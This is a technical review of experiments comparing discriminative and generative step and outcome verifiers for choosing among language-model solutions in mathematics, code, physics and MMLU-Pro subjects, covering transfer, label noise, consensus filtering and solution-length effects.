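The discriminative verifier in this experiment was a label-token model with no added scoring head, so the damage that Pan and colleagues attribute to such heads can't explain ThinkPRM's lead.

The discriminative verifier may have done worse in physics and code because so much training on mathematics had specialized it, rather than because it wrote nothing. It was trained on 98,000 solutions in batches of 8, or about 12,000 updates. ThinkPRM was trained with three passes over 1,000 checks in batches of 16, or about 190 updates. Khalifa and colleagues also used LoRA for ThinkPRM, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

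Another of their experiments makes this plausible. They trained another version of ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks, which improved its results on MATH-500 but caused "some performance drop on out-of-domain tasks". They give no figure for the drop, but it means that more training on mathematics can weaken transfer to other subjects even in a generative verifier.

The drop also fits poorly with the hypothesis that practice on mathematics builds a checking skill that works in any subject. If it did, 65 times as many examples should have helped in physics and code, or at least done no harm. The drop fits better with the view that a small amount of training makes the base model's abilities usable and that further training adapts the verifier to mathematics.

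Khalifa and colleagues also trained discriminative verifiers on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 solutions, but they report those results only for mathematics. Results for physics could have separated the effect of writing from the effect of heavy training. If the version trained on 1,000 solutions did no better in physics than the one trained on 98,000, the case for writing would be much stronger.

### What training added to the base model

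ThinkPRM's base model can also check solutions without verification training when prompted. Khalifa and colleagues compared prompted models with trained ones on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. The share of outputs with no readable verdict is in brackets.

| Base model | OlympiadBench F1, prompted | OlympiadBench F1, trained | Omni-MATH F1, prompted | Omni-MATH F1, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
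| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 (51.4%) | 76.3 (1.4%) | 5.4 (55.1%) | 75.7 (2.4%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 (18.2%) | 73.4 (1.1%) | 45.7 (20.9%) | 74.0 (1.4%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 (13.3%) | 87.3 (2.3%) | 67.8 (18.6%) | 85.7 (2.3%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 (7.9%) | 73.1 (15.1%) | 55.5 (10.9%) | 73.2 (7.9%) |

The gains are large, but the prompted models often failed for reasons other than missing an error. Some models solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, gave the verdict in the wrong format, or repeated themselves until they ran out of space. The smallest model scored far below random guessing, which gets 39.1 on OlympiadBench, and then gained about 70 points from only 1,000 examples.

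Unreadable outputs could account for much of the 14-billion-parameter model's gain from training. If they were counted as failures but would otherwise have been right as often as the readable ones, dividing each score by the share of readable outputs roughly corrects for them. The corrected scores are about 84 and 83 for the prompted model, and 89 and 88 for ThinkPRM, which shrinks the benefit of training from 15 and 18 points to around 5. The true benefit is probably larger than that, because models may loop more often on problems they can't check.

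The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the same model for the index of the first wrong step, its scores rose to 77.7 and 76.6 without any training, although about 17% of its outputs were still unreadable. With the rough correction, the prompted model would score higher than ThinkPRM. For QwQ-32B-Preview, training raised the OlympiadBench score even though unreadable outputs became more common, so readability can't explain that gain. But asking for the first wrong step raised this model's scores to 65.4 and 69.0, most of the way to its trained scores.

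In mathematics, then, much of ThinkPRM's gain from training seems to come from more reliable use of an ability its base model already had, as the inherited-knowledge hypothesis predicts. Comparing the trained and prompted verifiers in a new subject would be more informative, but Khalifa and colleagues do not state the margin between them in physics or code.

Training also made longer checking more useful. On 200 Omni-MATH problems, the researchers made each model continue with phrases such as "Let me double check". The prompted model got worse after about 16,000 tokens, while ThinkPRM kept improving and finished 15 F1 points ahead of the discriminative verifier. Averaging four separate checks also helped, adding more than 5 points on MATH-500 for the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM in a guided search, where the verifier scores partial solutions and the solver continues only the best ones.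 In ordinary answer selection, eight checks were hardly better than four.

### Step labels and difficult questions

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether their filter needs step labels by comparing it with one that looked only at whether the verdict on the last step agreed with the correctness of the solver's final answer. The looser filter kept 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 for the usual one, but it produced a substantially worse verifier for guided search on MATH-500.

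Checks that reach the right final verdict but misjudge steps along the way therefore make poor training examples for verifiers used in guided search. Guided search is a demanding test because the verifier has to judge solutions that don't yet have a final answer. The result may not extend to choosing among finished solutions in other subjects, where Lee and colleagues found that generative outcome verifiers did better than generative step verifiers after training on many subjects.

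ThinkPRM's advantage over the discriminative verifier came mainly from harder questions. Khalifa and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solve each physics question 32 times, then sorted the questions into four difficulty levels by its success rate. ThinkPRM did better than the discriminative verifier on the three hardest levels, and also on levels 3 to 5 of the five in MATH-500. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that ThinkPRM's ability to reason lets it check harder solutions more effectively.

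That fits the argument that writing provides extra computation, since harder physics questions probably need longer calculations. But any verifier that is better than its rival would show a similar pattern. When a solver gets an easy question right in nearly all its attempts, almost any choice among them is correct, so two verifiers can differ only slightly in accuracy. A few questions could also change the physics result. If the four levels were equal in size, each would contain about 21 questions, and one question would change the accuracy by nearly 5 points.

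### Reasoning models as verifiers without any verification training

If a base model already has most of the ability to check solutions, prompting a strong reasoning model might be enough. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*. They prompted R1-Distill-Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write a separate check of each step and to judge the whole solution. They then averaged the step-based score with the whole-solution score.

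They compared these prompted verifiers with two kinds of trained models that generate no text. The Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models are step verifiers trained on mathematics, and the Skywork models are outcome reward models. Three solvers generated 64 solutions to each question in seven benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks were in mathematics, and the other two were GPQA and LeetCode, a set of programming problems.

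A generative verifier uses much more computation per solution than a discriminative one, so Kim and colleagues gave the generative verifiers 8 candidates and the discriminative ones 64 to make the total computation comparable. The generative verifiers scored 4.3 to 6.6 points higher.

Having 64 candidates is not purely an advantage. In their explanation, a verifier's score for a solution x is

E(x) = u(x) + δ(x)

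where u(x) is the solution's true quality and δ(x) is the verifier's error. Best-of-N picks the highest E(x), and with more candidates there is a greater chance that one of them wins because of a large positive error. Suppose a verifier gives its top scores to 2% of a solver's solutions, all of them wrong. The chance that a set of candidates includes at least one of these is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%, with 8 candidates and 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%, with 64. A verifier is likely to make more such errors outside its training subject. Comparing 64 candidates with 8 may therefore exaggerate the weakness of a discriminative verifier that would do reasonably well with fewer.

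Kim and colleagues also give every verifier's results with 8 candidates. The figures below are averages over the seven benchmarks and three solvers. A single solution per question gave 38.2%.

| Verifier | What it judges | Writes a check | Accuracy with 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | Whole solution | No | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Steps | No | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Steps | No | 48.2% |
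| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | Steps | Yes | 48.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | Steps and whole solution | Yes | 50.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | Steps | Yes | 50.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | Whole solution | Yes | 51.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | Steps and whole solution | Yes | 52.0% |

The generative verifiers still lead, but some of their margin comes from combining two judgements. When both kinds of verifier judge only steps, the prompted 32-billion-parameter model scores 2.1 points higher than a discriminative verifier more than twice its size.

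Kim and colleagues also tested models that other developers had trained to write evaluations. With 8 candidates, these reached 41.7% to 43.8%, compared with 48.7% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which was not trained to evaluate and judged whole solutions. Kim and colleagues take this as a hint that an evaluator's ability to solve problems matters more than training in evaluation. The comparison is loose because the models were built on different base models and the specialized ones wrote shorter checks.

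These results favor inherited ability over a skill learned in verification training, since the prompted models had no verification training. But reasoning models often question and revise their own work while solving a problem, so they may have learned a general checking skill in their earlier training.

### How splitting a program affects its score

The discriminative step verifiers did especially badly on LeetCode. They chose worse programs than the discriminative outcome models did, and their results stopped improving after fewer candidates than on other benchmarks. Kim and colleagues suggest this happened because the step verifiers were trained only on mathematics, and because the usual practice of splitting solutions into steps at line breaks may not suit code.

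In a written mathematics solution, a blank line often marks the end of a step. In a program, a blank line may separate a variable from the loop that uses it, or there may be no blank lines at all. A verifier could then give a low score to a fragment that makes sense only with the lines after it. This problem affected the prompted reasoning models less, because another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, divided the solutions into steps for them.

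As a control, Kim and colleagues also gave the discriminative verifiers solutions that a language model had split into steps. With 8 candidates, the 7-billion-parameter verifier rose from 45.8% to 47.1% and the 72-billion-parameter one from 48.2% to 49.9%. The better splitting removed about four fifths of the larger verifier's gap to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model judging steps, leaving 0.4 points.

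The published averages combine all seven benchmarks, so the control does not show how much of the discriminative verifiers' trouble with code came from line-break splitting. If the larger verifier's average gain of 1.65 points came entirely from LeetCode, its accuracy there would have risen by nearly 12 points. If the gain was spread evenly, its accuracy on LeetCode would have risen by only 1.65 points, and most of its weakness on code would remain.

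Splitting solutions into steps causes problems for generative verifiers as well. Kim and colleagues examined 90 solutions with correct final answers in which the prompted 7-billion-parameter model had flagged a step. The step did contain an error in 44% of cases, but in another 13% the model had flagged text that was incomplete or garbled because of where the solution was split.

Outcome verifiers read the whole program, so splitting can't explain why the reasoning models judging whole solutions also did better than the Skywork models on LeetCode. However, the Skywork models were not trained specifically to recognize correct programs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of writing either.

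### Economics, engineering and law

Kim and colleagues also tested the verifiers on three MMLU-Pro subjects that are further from mathematics and code. The solvers were Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the latter was also one of the verifiers. The discriminative verifiers again chose from 64 solutions and the generative verifiers from 8.

| Verifier | Economics, Llama solver | Engineering, Llama solver | Law, Llama solver | Economics, R1 solver | Engineering, R1 solver | Law, R1 solver |
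|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one answer | 74.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 69.5 | 53.0 | 17.5 |
| Skywork, 27B | 80.5 | 42.5 | 51.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 74.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 26.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B, writing | 79.0 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 75.0 | 52.0 | 28.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B, writing | 81.0 | 56.5 | 47.5 | 79.0 | 54.0 | 32.0 |

The 32-billion-parameter generative verifier has the best average, 58.3%, compared with 53.3% for the larger discriminative step verifier. Its biggest lead is 15 points, in engineering with the Llama solver. There, using the discriminative verifier to choose among 64 solutions was worse than taking one answer without a verifier.

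For the same solver's law answers, the writing verifier gained only 2 points over a single answer and did slightly worse than both discriminative models in the table. With the other solver, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the larger writing verifier was 6 points ahead of the discriminative step verifier in law and only 2 points ahead in engineering. The first solver's results would make sense if writing mainly helps with calculation, since engineering questions involve more of it than legal ones, but the second solver's results don't fit that explanation.

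All these scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per subject and a standard error of around 3.5 points for a score near 50%. Only the largest differences between individual entries are likely to be real. The discriminative step verifiers also chose from more candidates, which adds to the uncertainty because they had more chances to select a solution they had scored too highly.

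R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also improved its own accuracy on law questions, from 17.5% to 28.5%, despite its weak knowledge of the subject. This improvement was possible only on questions where at least one of its 8 attempts was right, so the result does not show that it would detect a factual error repeated in all of them.

### Discriminative verifiers that carried over to code

Discriminative verifiers trained on mathematics sometimes work on code. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two discriminative verifiers from Qwen2.5-72B, one on mathematics and one on programming problems. Each has an added head that scores every step.

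The mathematics data combined PRM800K with Math-Shepherd, a collection of automatically labeled solutions. Chen and colleagues kept a step only when several language models agreed on where the error was. For code, a language model wrote reasoning and programs for problems from three existing collections, and a language model labeled the results. The verifiers chose among 8 solutions to each problem in four code benchmarks, or among 4 when the solver was QwQ-32B-Preview.

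| Solver and method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, majority vote | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, mathematics-trained | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, code-trained | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, majority vote | 85.8 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, mathematics-trained | 91.5 | 78.8 | 30.3 | 60.1 |
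| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, code-trained | 89.0 | 78.4 | 29.7 | 60.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, majority vote | 86.8 | 76.0 | 40.1 | 54.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, mathematics-trained | 89.6 | 76.2 | 41.9 | 54.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, code-trained | 86.0 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 53.1 |

The mathematics-trained verifier beat the code-trained one in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and lost in two. Its average lead of 0.9 points is too small to mean much. It also beat majority voting in eleven of the twelve, by 2.7 points on average. This gain was largest for the weakest solver (4.7 points) and smallest for QwQ-32B-Preview (1.1 points), although QwQ had only half as many candidates.

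The near-tie may partly reflect weak training data for code. Several models had to agree on each label in the mathematics data, and some labels originally came from people. Chen and colleagues do not describe the same agreement filter for code. A code-trained verifier with equally good labels might have done better, which would make transfer from mathematics look less complete. The gain over majority voting is better evidence of transfer because it does not depend on the quality of the code labels.

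They also looked for a common pattern in the responses that the mathematics-trained verifier chose. For each response, they multiplied each of a reference model's weights by its gradient to estimate how strongly the response engaged that weight, and compared the resulting profiles. Mathematics and code responses had an average similarity score of 26.75, which rose to 30.95 when the verifier had selected both sets. They conclude that the verifier gives higher scores to similar reasoning patterns in both subjects, and give an example in which it scores responses higher when the solver reconsiders its work.

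A verifier that prefers solutions in which the solver reconsiders could raise accuracy without actually checking the solutions, because solvers that reconsider may be right more often. This preference would easily transfer to code, but it would not help the verifier reject a confident, well-organized solution that contains a mistake. Correct solutions might also resemble one another more than incorrect ones do, in which case any good verifier would raise the similarity. The measurement does not show which explanation is right.

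A more recent result also shows transfer to code. *GPRM* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter step verifier for mathematics and tests how well it recognizes correct answers in several subjects. It scored 0.71 on MATH, 0.67 on MMLU-Pro, 0.65 on the programming set MBPP-Plus and 0.58 on GPQA. Several much larger general-purpose reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.59 on the programming set, although Athene-RM-70B reached 0.68. On GPQA, no reward model in that group scored above 0.59. The verifier's mathematical background seems to have hurt its score on code less than graduate-level science hurt every model's score on GPQA.

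### Why the results differ

Khalifa and colleagues describe discriminative verifiers as fragile outside their training subject, while Chen and colleagues report robust transfer. Their measurements are compatible because the two groups compared their discriminative verifiers with different things.

| Study | Base of the discriminative step verifier | Comparison | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | A writing verifier from the same base model | Up to 32 |
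| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | Prompted reasoning models | 64 against 8, or 8 each |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | A code-trained discriminative verifier and majority voting | 8, or 4 for QwQ |

A discriminative verifier can beat majority voting on code and still choose worse programs than a generative verifier would. Chen and colleagues didn't test a generative verifier, so their results don't show that generative verification is unnecessary.

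The difference is easier to see on LiveCodeBench, because Khalifa and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model as the solver there. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the mathematics-trained discriminative verifier raised accuracy from 14.2% for a single program to 22.6%, so discriminative verifiers do not always fail on these problems. The 4.5-point deficit that Khalifa and colleagues found was relative to ThinkPRM, and their discriminative verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as Chen and colleagues' verifier.

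The base model probably accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Qwen2.5-72B is a large general-purpose model whose pretraining almost certainly included a lot of code, while the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM verifiers come from models specialized in mathematics. Kim and colleagues found these verifiers weak on LeetCode, and Khalifa and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter one also struggled on LiveCodeBench. Among verifiers with similar training in mathematics, those whose base models probably knew more about code tended to do better on it.

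That pattern supports the inherited-knowledge explanation, but none of these studies varied the base model while keeping the verification data and the test fixed. Chen and colleagues came close by training verifiers from Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. However, they compared the sizes only in mathematics, where accuracy rose quickly at first and then more slowly as size increased. For code, they used only the largest base model.

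The number of candidate solutions also matters. Chen and colleagues never used more than 8, which limits the damage from an overrated solution. The discriminative verifiers looked weakest in tests with 32 or 64 candidates. A developer who samples only a few solutions may lose little by using a discriminative verifier, especially since it takes much less compute to run.

Physics and code are also favorable subjects for a verifier trained on mathematics, because they depend less on recall than medicine and law do. Of those last two, the results here cover only law, where the advantage of writing depended on the solver.

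## A controlled comparison across fourteen subjects

Most of the comparisons so far changed several things at once, such as the training data, the base model or the number of candidates. Lee and colleagues kept more of these fixed. They trained discriminative and generative versions of both an outcome verifier and a step verifier. In each experiment, all four started from the same base model and learned from the same pool of solutions. This lets them estimate separately how much a verifier gains from being generative and from judging step by step.

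### Four verifiers from the same base models

Lee and colleagues trained their mathematics verifiers on PRM800K, using R1-Distill-Qwen base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For the wider comparison, they used base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and trained them on MMLU-Pro questions from all 14 categories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 84,098 solutions to 5,750 training questions, and the step labels came from *VersaPRM*. The test set contained another 2,063 questions.

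QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, wrote four checks of each solution as training data for the generative verifiers. Consensus filtering left 171,780 checks for the outcome verifier and only 94,156, about half as many, for the step verifier. All four verifiers were trained with LoRA for one pass through their data. The LoRA settings differed because the discriminative verifiers scored about 2 points lower with the settings that suited the generative ones.

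### Results in mathematics and on MMLU-Pro

In mathematics, the generative verifiers chose better answers than the discriminative ones, which agrees with Khalifa and colleagues' results. The generative outcome verifier did slightly better than the generative step verifier. The discriminative step verifier did better than the discriminative outcome verifier, which did worse than a plain majority vote with the smallest base model.

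The order changed on MMLU-Pro. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy for five solvers, with verifiers made from the 14-billion-parameter base model.

| Solver | One answer | Majority vote | Discriminative outcome | Discriminative step | Generative outcome | Generative step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
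| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 53.2 | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The generative outcome verifier scored highest with every solver. With 16 candidates, the generative step verifier scored about the same as the discriminative step verifier, although Lee and colleagues call the generative one "not competitive". It scored around 0.6 points lower with three solvers and about 1 point higher with the other two. With 2,063 questions, the standard error of a single score is also about 1 point.

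Its weakness is clearer with four candidates, where it trailed the discriminative step verifier for all five solvers, by as much as 2.3 points. But it gained more from each increase in the number of candidates. With the largest solver, going from 8 candidates to 16 raised its accuracy from 72.9% to 73.8%, while the discriminative outcome verifier's fell from 72.5% to 72.2%. This fits Kim and colleagues' argument that a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that a verifier badly overrates.

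Making the verifier generative therefore added 3.6 points on average for outcome verifiers and almost nothing for step verifiers. Tuning does not seem to explain the difference. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the solver, the generative step verifier was nearly 6 points less accurate than the generative outcome verifier. Halving the step verifier's learning rate left its accuracy unchanged, and doubling its LoRA rank added 0.3 points.

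Writing also takes a lot of time. A discriminative verifier took 0.0005 seconds per solution, while the two generative verifiers took 0.0306 and 0.0571 seconds, or roughly 60 and 115 times as long. For 16 candidates, a discriminative verifier would take less than a hundredth of a second, and a generative one would take about half a second to a second. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either discriminative verifier raised accuracy almost 15 points above that of a single answer, and the generative outcome verifier raised it another 5.

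### New exams and single-subject training

The MMLU-Pro verifiers were trained on all 14 subjects in the test, so these scores show which design learned most from a mixed training set. They are not evidence of transfer, which two further experiments come closer to testing.

In one test, Lee and colleagues applied the verifiers trained on MMLU-Pro to GPQA-Diamond and to two professional exam sets, MedQA in medicine and LEXam in law. Both generative verifiers beat both discriminative ones on MedQA and LEXam, even though the generative step verifier had been no better than the discriminative ones on MMLU-Pro. The test covered only two solvers, and the results appear as charts without exact scores. Still, they suggest that written step checks can work outside mathematics.

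The exams are new, but the training set already included their subjects. It had 500 law questions and 456 health questions, along with the biology, chemistry and physics that GPQA-Diamond covers. The results show that generative verifiers perform better when the style and source of the questions change. They do not show that a verifier would do as well in medicine without training on medical solutions. They also do not separate skill at checking from medical and legal knowledge that the base model already had.

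In the other experiment, Lee and colleagues trained each verifier on a single MMLU-Pro subject, tested it on that subject, and compared it with the version trained on all 14. The discriminative verifiers did much worse when trained on one subject, and the outcome verifier declined slightly more than the step verifier. The generative verifiers did only slightly worse, and in some subjects they improved.

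Lee and colleagues conclude that generative verifiers need less training data. A law-only verifier was trained on 7,806 solutions and a history-only one on 1,275, compared with 84,098 for the full version. Training on the other subjects must have helped the discriminative verifiers, but it could have given them a general ability to judge steps or just more training in producing well-calibrated scores.

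The generative verifiers' small loss fits the inherited-knowledge hypothesis. If training on physics and economics taught a checking skill that also works in law, a verifier trained only on law should do noticeably worse than one trained on all 14 subjects. But a few thousand checks in one subject might be enough to teach a general skill, in which case the other 13 subjects would add little. Training on one subject and testing on another would help separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues did not report such a test.

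### Errors that add up with length

One reason Lee and colleagues give for the step verifiers' results on MMLU-Pro is that a longer solution gives a verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, and rejects a solution if it flags any step. A correct 5-step solution then passes with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%, and a correct 40-step solution with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

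This matters most when candidates differ in length. If the same verifier misses half of all wrong steps, a 5-step solution with one wrong step passes 46% of the time, slightly more often than the correct 40-step solution.

Lee and colleagues put the argument in terms of the logarithm of the verifier's score. Let uₜ be the true probability that step t is correct, given that all the earlier steps are. The probability that a solution x with T steps is correct is then f(x) = u₁ × … × u_T. A discriminative step verifier estimates each factor as ûₜ and multiplies the estimates, so its log error is a sum over steps:

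Δ = Σ (log ûₜ − log uₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T

Each term consists of a systematic bias and a random part with a mean of zero. The bias can only increase the expected squared error, so a lower bound needs only the variance of the summed random parts. The theorem makes three assumptions about them:

- Their variance, averaged over the steps, is at least σ².
- Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and closer errors have a covariance of at least −ρ, which limits how far they can cancel out.
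- σ² is greater than 2kρ, so cancellation never removes all the noise.

At most kT pairs of steps are close enough to be correlated, and each pair counts twice in the variance of a sum. The expected squared error therefore grows at least in proportion to the length:

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T

With σ² = 0.01 and 2kρ = 0.004, the bound is 0.03 for a 5-step solution and 0.24 for a 40-step one. Taking square roots and exponentiating shows that the verifier's score is typically off by a factor of at least 1.2 for 5 steps and 1.6 for 40.

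A generative step verifier adds noise because it samples its check. If this noise has an average variance of τ² per step, the bound for a single check becomes (σ² + τ² − 2kρ)T. Averaging several checks reduces the noise but pushes the logarithm of the score upward, because the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. For example, two checks that score 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, while averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.3. Lee and colleagues prove that, under a further assumption about the spread of the scores, this upward shift also grows with length.

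For an outcome verifier, the theorem gives an upper limit with no T in it:

E[ε²] ≤ τ²ₒ + β²ₒ

Here ε is the verifier's log error, τ²ₒ is an upper bound on its random variance, and β²ₒ is its average squared bias. The result follows almost directly from its main assumption, that the variance bound does not depend on solution length. This may not hold for a generative outcome verifier, which is prompted to check the solution step by step and could easily make more mistakes on 40 steps than on 5.

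The verifiers in the theorem also differ somewhat from those in the experiments, where the discriminative step verifier used the lowest step score, not the product, and the generative one used the probability of a final "Yes". The theorem also assumes that a solution with a correct last step has no earlier errors. This excludes solutions that recover from a mistake, which are a separate part of Lee and colleagues' explanation.

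Their measurements support the general idea better than the theorem does. When they sorted MMLU-Pro solutions into eight groups by number of steps, both step verifiers did worse relative to the outcome verifiers as solutions got longer. They also correlated the average number of steps in each subject's solutions with each verifier's gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.608 for the generative step verifier, −0.058 for the discriminative step verifier, 0.399 for the generative outcome verifier, and 0.316 for the discriminative outcome verifier.

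Each correlation is based on only 14 subjects. If the subjects are independent, the 95% confidence interval around −0.608 runs from about −0.86 to −0.11, so the relationship could be strong or very weak. The near-zero correlation for the discriminative step verifier is a bigger problem for the theory, because the theorem predicts growing errors for both step verifiers. But its interval runs from −0.57 to 0.49, so a moderate effect is still possible. On this evidence, length hurt the generative step verifier more than the theorem can explain.

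### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Lee and colleagues looked separately at ProcessBench solutions with at least one wrong step and a correct final answer, which made up 15.3% of the total. The step verifiers were especially bad at recognizing these answers as correct. Using the 7-billion-parameter base model instead of the 1.5-billion-parameter one improved the outcome verifiers on these solutions but made the step verifiers worse.

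The test measures only whether the final answer is correct, so a larger step verifier may have scored lower because it was better at finding incorrect steps.

The training labels don't fully explain why the outcome verifiers did better. Lee and colleagues labeled a PRM800K solution correct for the outcome verifiers only if every step was correct, so these verifiers were never trained to accept solutions that recovered from an error. They may have accepted more such solutions because they missed more errors.

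The outcome verifiers did use the steps, however. When Lee and colleagues replaced every step except the last with steps from other solutions, the verifiers' scores fell sharply, and they fell more with the larger base model. A verifier that had only memorized the right answers would have scored about the same.

Some researchers have kept step verifiers but changed the labeling rule. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that the usual rule, under which a solution is correct only if every step is, fails when solvers backtrack. It proposes treating a solution as a graph of claims that the solver can add, change or delete. If the solver dropped a minus sign and later restored it, the finished graph would then contain no error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes labels that mark which steps carry an error forward and where the solver breaks away from it. A mathematics verifier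 trained on these labels did better than other openly available step verifiers. Step verifiers could therefore learn to credit a recovery if their labels allowed for one.

### Noisy step labels

Another explanation is that the step labels outside mathematics contain more mistakes. To test how much this matters, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step. As they flipped more labels, the discriminative step verifier's performance dropped sharply, while the generative step verifier was much less affected.

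Consensus filtering may be part of the reason. If a flipped label marks a plainly correct step as wrong, few written checks will match it, so the filter discards most checks of that solution. The discriminative verifier still trains on the flipped label.

A labeling model's mistakes can be systematic, though. If the labeling model and the model that writes the checks make the same error, a bad check will match the bad label and pass the filter. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) found another systematic problem in mathematics, where a model that had the right answer tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and to reject sound steps in solutions that ended wrongly. The labels for MMLU-Pro also came from a model that had the right answers.

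Rahman and colleagues had a model check each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, then took a majority vote on each step. The votes agreed with the researchers' own annotations on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Verifiers trained on the voted labels did slightly better than those trained on labels from a model that knew the answers.

Lee and colleagues tried to correct the MMLU-Pro labels with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which replaced about 60% of them. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the solver, best-of-16 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6% for the discriminative step verifier and from 64.3% to 64.8% for the generative one. The generative outcome verifier scored 70.0%. Either label noise explains only a small part of the gap, or the new labels had many of the same faults as the old ones.

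### Filtering that removes long solutions

Consensus filtering removes more long solutions than short ones from a step verifier's training set, because the check must match every step label. If a check matches each label 95% of the time, it matches all the labels of a 5-step solution 77% of the time, but those of a 40-step solution only 13% of the time. The step verifier therefore trains on few long solutions. For an outcome verifier, the check has to match only one verdict, regardless of the solution's length.

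On MMLU-Pro, 28% of the checks remained for the generative step verifier and 51% for the generative outcome verifier. Lee and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the lengths of the remaining solutions differed from those in the test. This distance is the smallest average change in length needed to turn one set into the other. If one set has lengths of 3, 5 and 10 steps and the other has 3, 5 and 7, the distance is 1.

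| Training data | Distance in mathematics | Distance on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2.760 | 0.202 |
| Generative outcome verifier | 2.430 | 0.532 |
| Generative step verifier | 1.600 | 3.083 |

Filtering for the step verifier happened to bring training lengths closer to test lengths in mathematics, but moved them much further away on MMLU-Pro. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between the gap in training and test lengths and the generative step verifier's gain over majority voting was −0.625. For the other three verifiers, it was between 0.048 and 0.345.

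This correlation is as uncertain as the one for length, with a 95% interval from about −0.87 to −0.14. Engineering may also have a large influence on it. The distance there was 12.7, and only 13.5% of the checks survived. The next highest distance was 6.9 in chemistry, followed by physics, mathematics and business. These subjects involve a lot of calculation and probably tend to have long solutions, so the correlations with length and with distance may reflect the same pattern.

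The pattern is still evidence about the two hypotheses. The distances were small in law (1.3), health (1.0) and history (0.6). The generative step verifier thus tended to gain least over majority voting in subjects with many calculations, where an error is often visible from the text alone. A lack of legal or medical facts would have produced the opposite pattern.

Lee and colleagues also tested the filtering explanation by relaxing the filter. They kept a check if it approved every step of a solution with a correct answer, or found a wrong step in a solution with an incorrect answer. The share of checks kept rose from 28% to 45.5%, and the distance fell by about a third, from 3.083 to 2.001. Best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, which closed a tenth of the gap to the generative outcome verifier.

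Relabeling with Gemini produced almost the same gain, even though it slightly increased the distance, to 3.265. Many more checks passed the filter with either change, so the extra training data may have helped more than the change in length. Neither helped much in engineering, where about 14% of checks passed in both cases.

Khalifa and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where a looser filter gave a worse verifier for guided search.

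### Whether writing or stepwise training failed

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the problem arose when a verifier learned to write a separate verdict on every step by imitating filtered checks. Written checking gave the outcome verifier a clear advantage with all five solvers, and that verifier's written check also goes through the solution step by step. Judging steps was not a problem in general, since the discriminative step verifier was about as good as the discriminative outcome verifier.

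It is harder to tell which part of that training was at fault. Better labels and looser filtering each helped slightly, but Lee and colleagues do not report combining them. The generative step verifier was also trained on fewer checks, and it learned to reject a solution at the first wrong step even if the solver later recovered.

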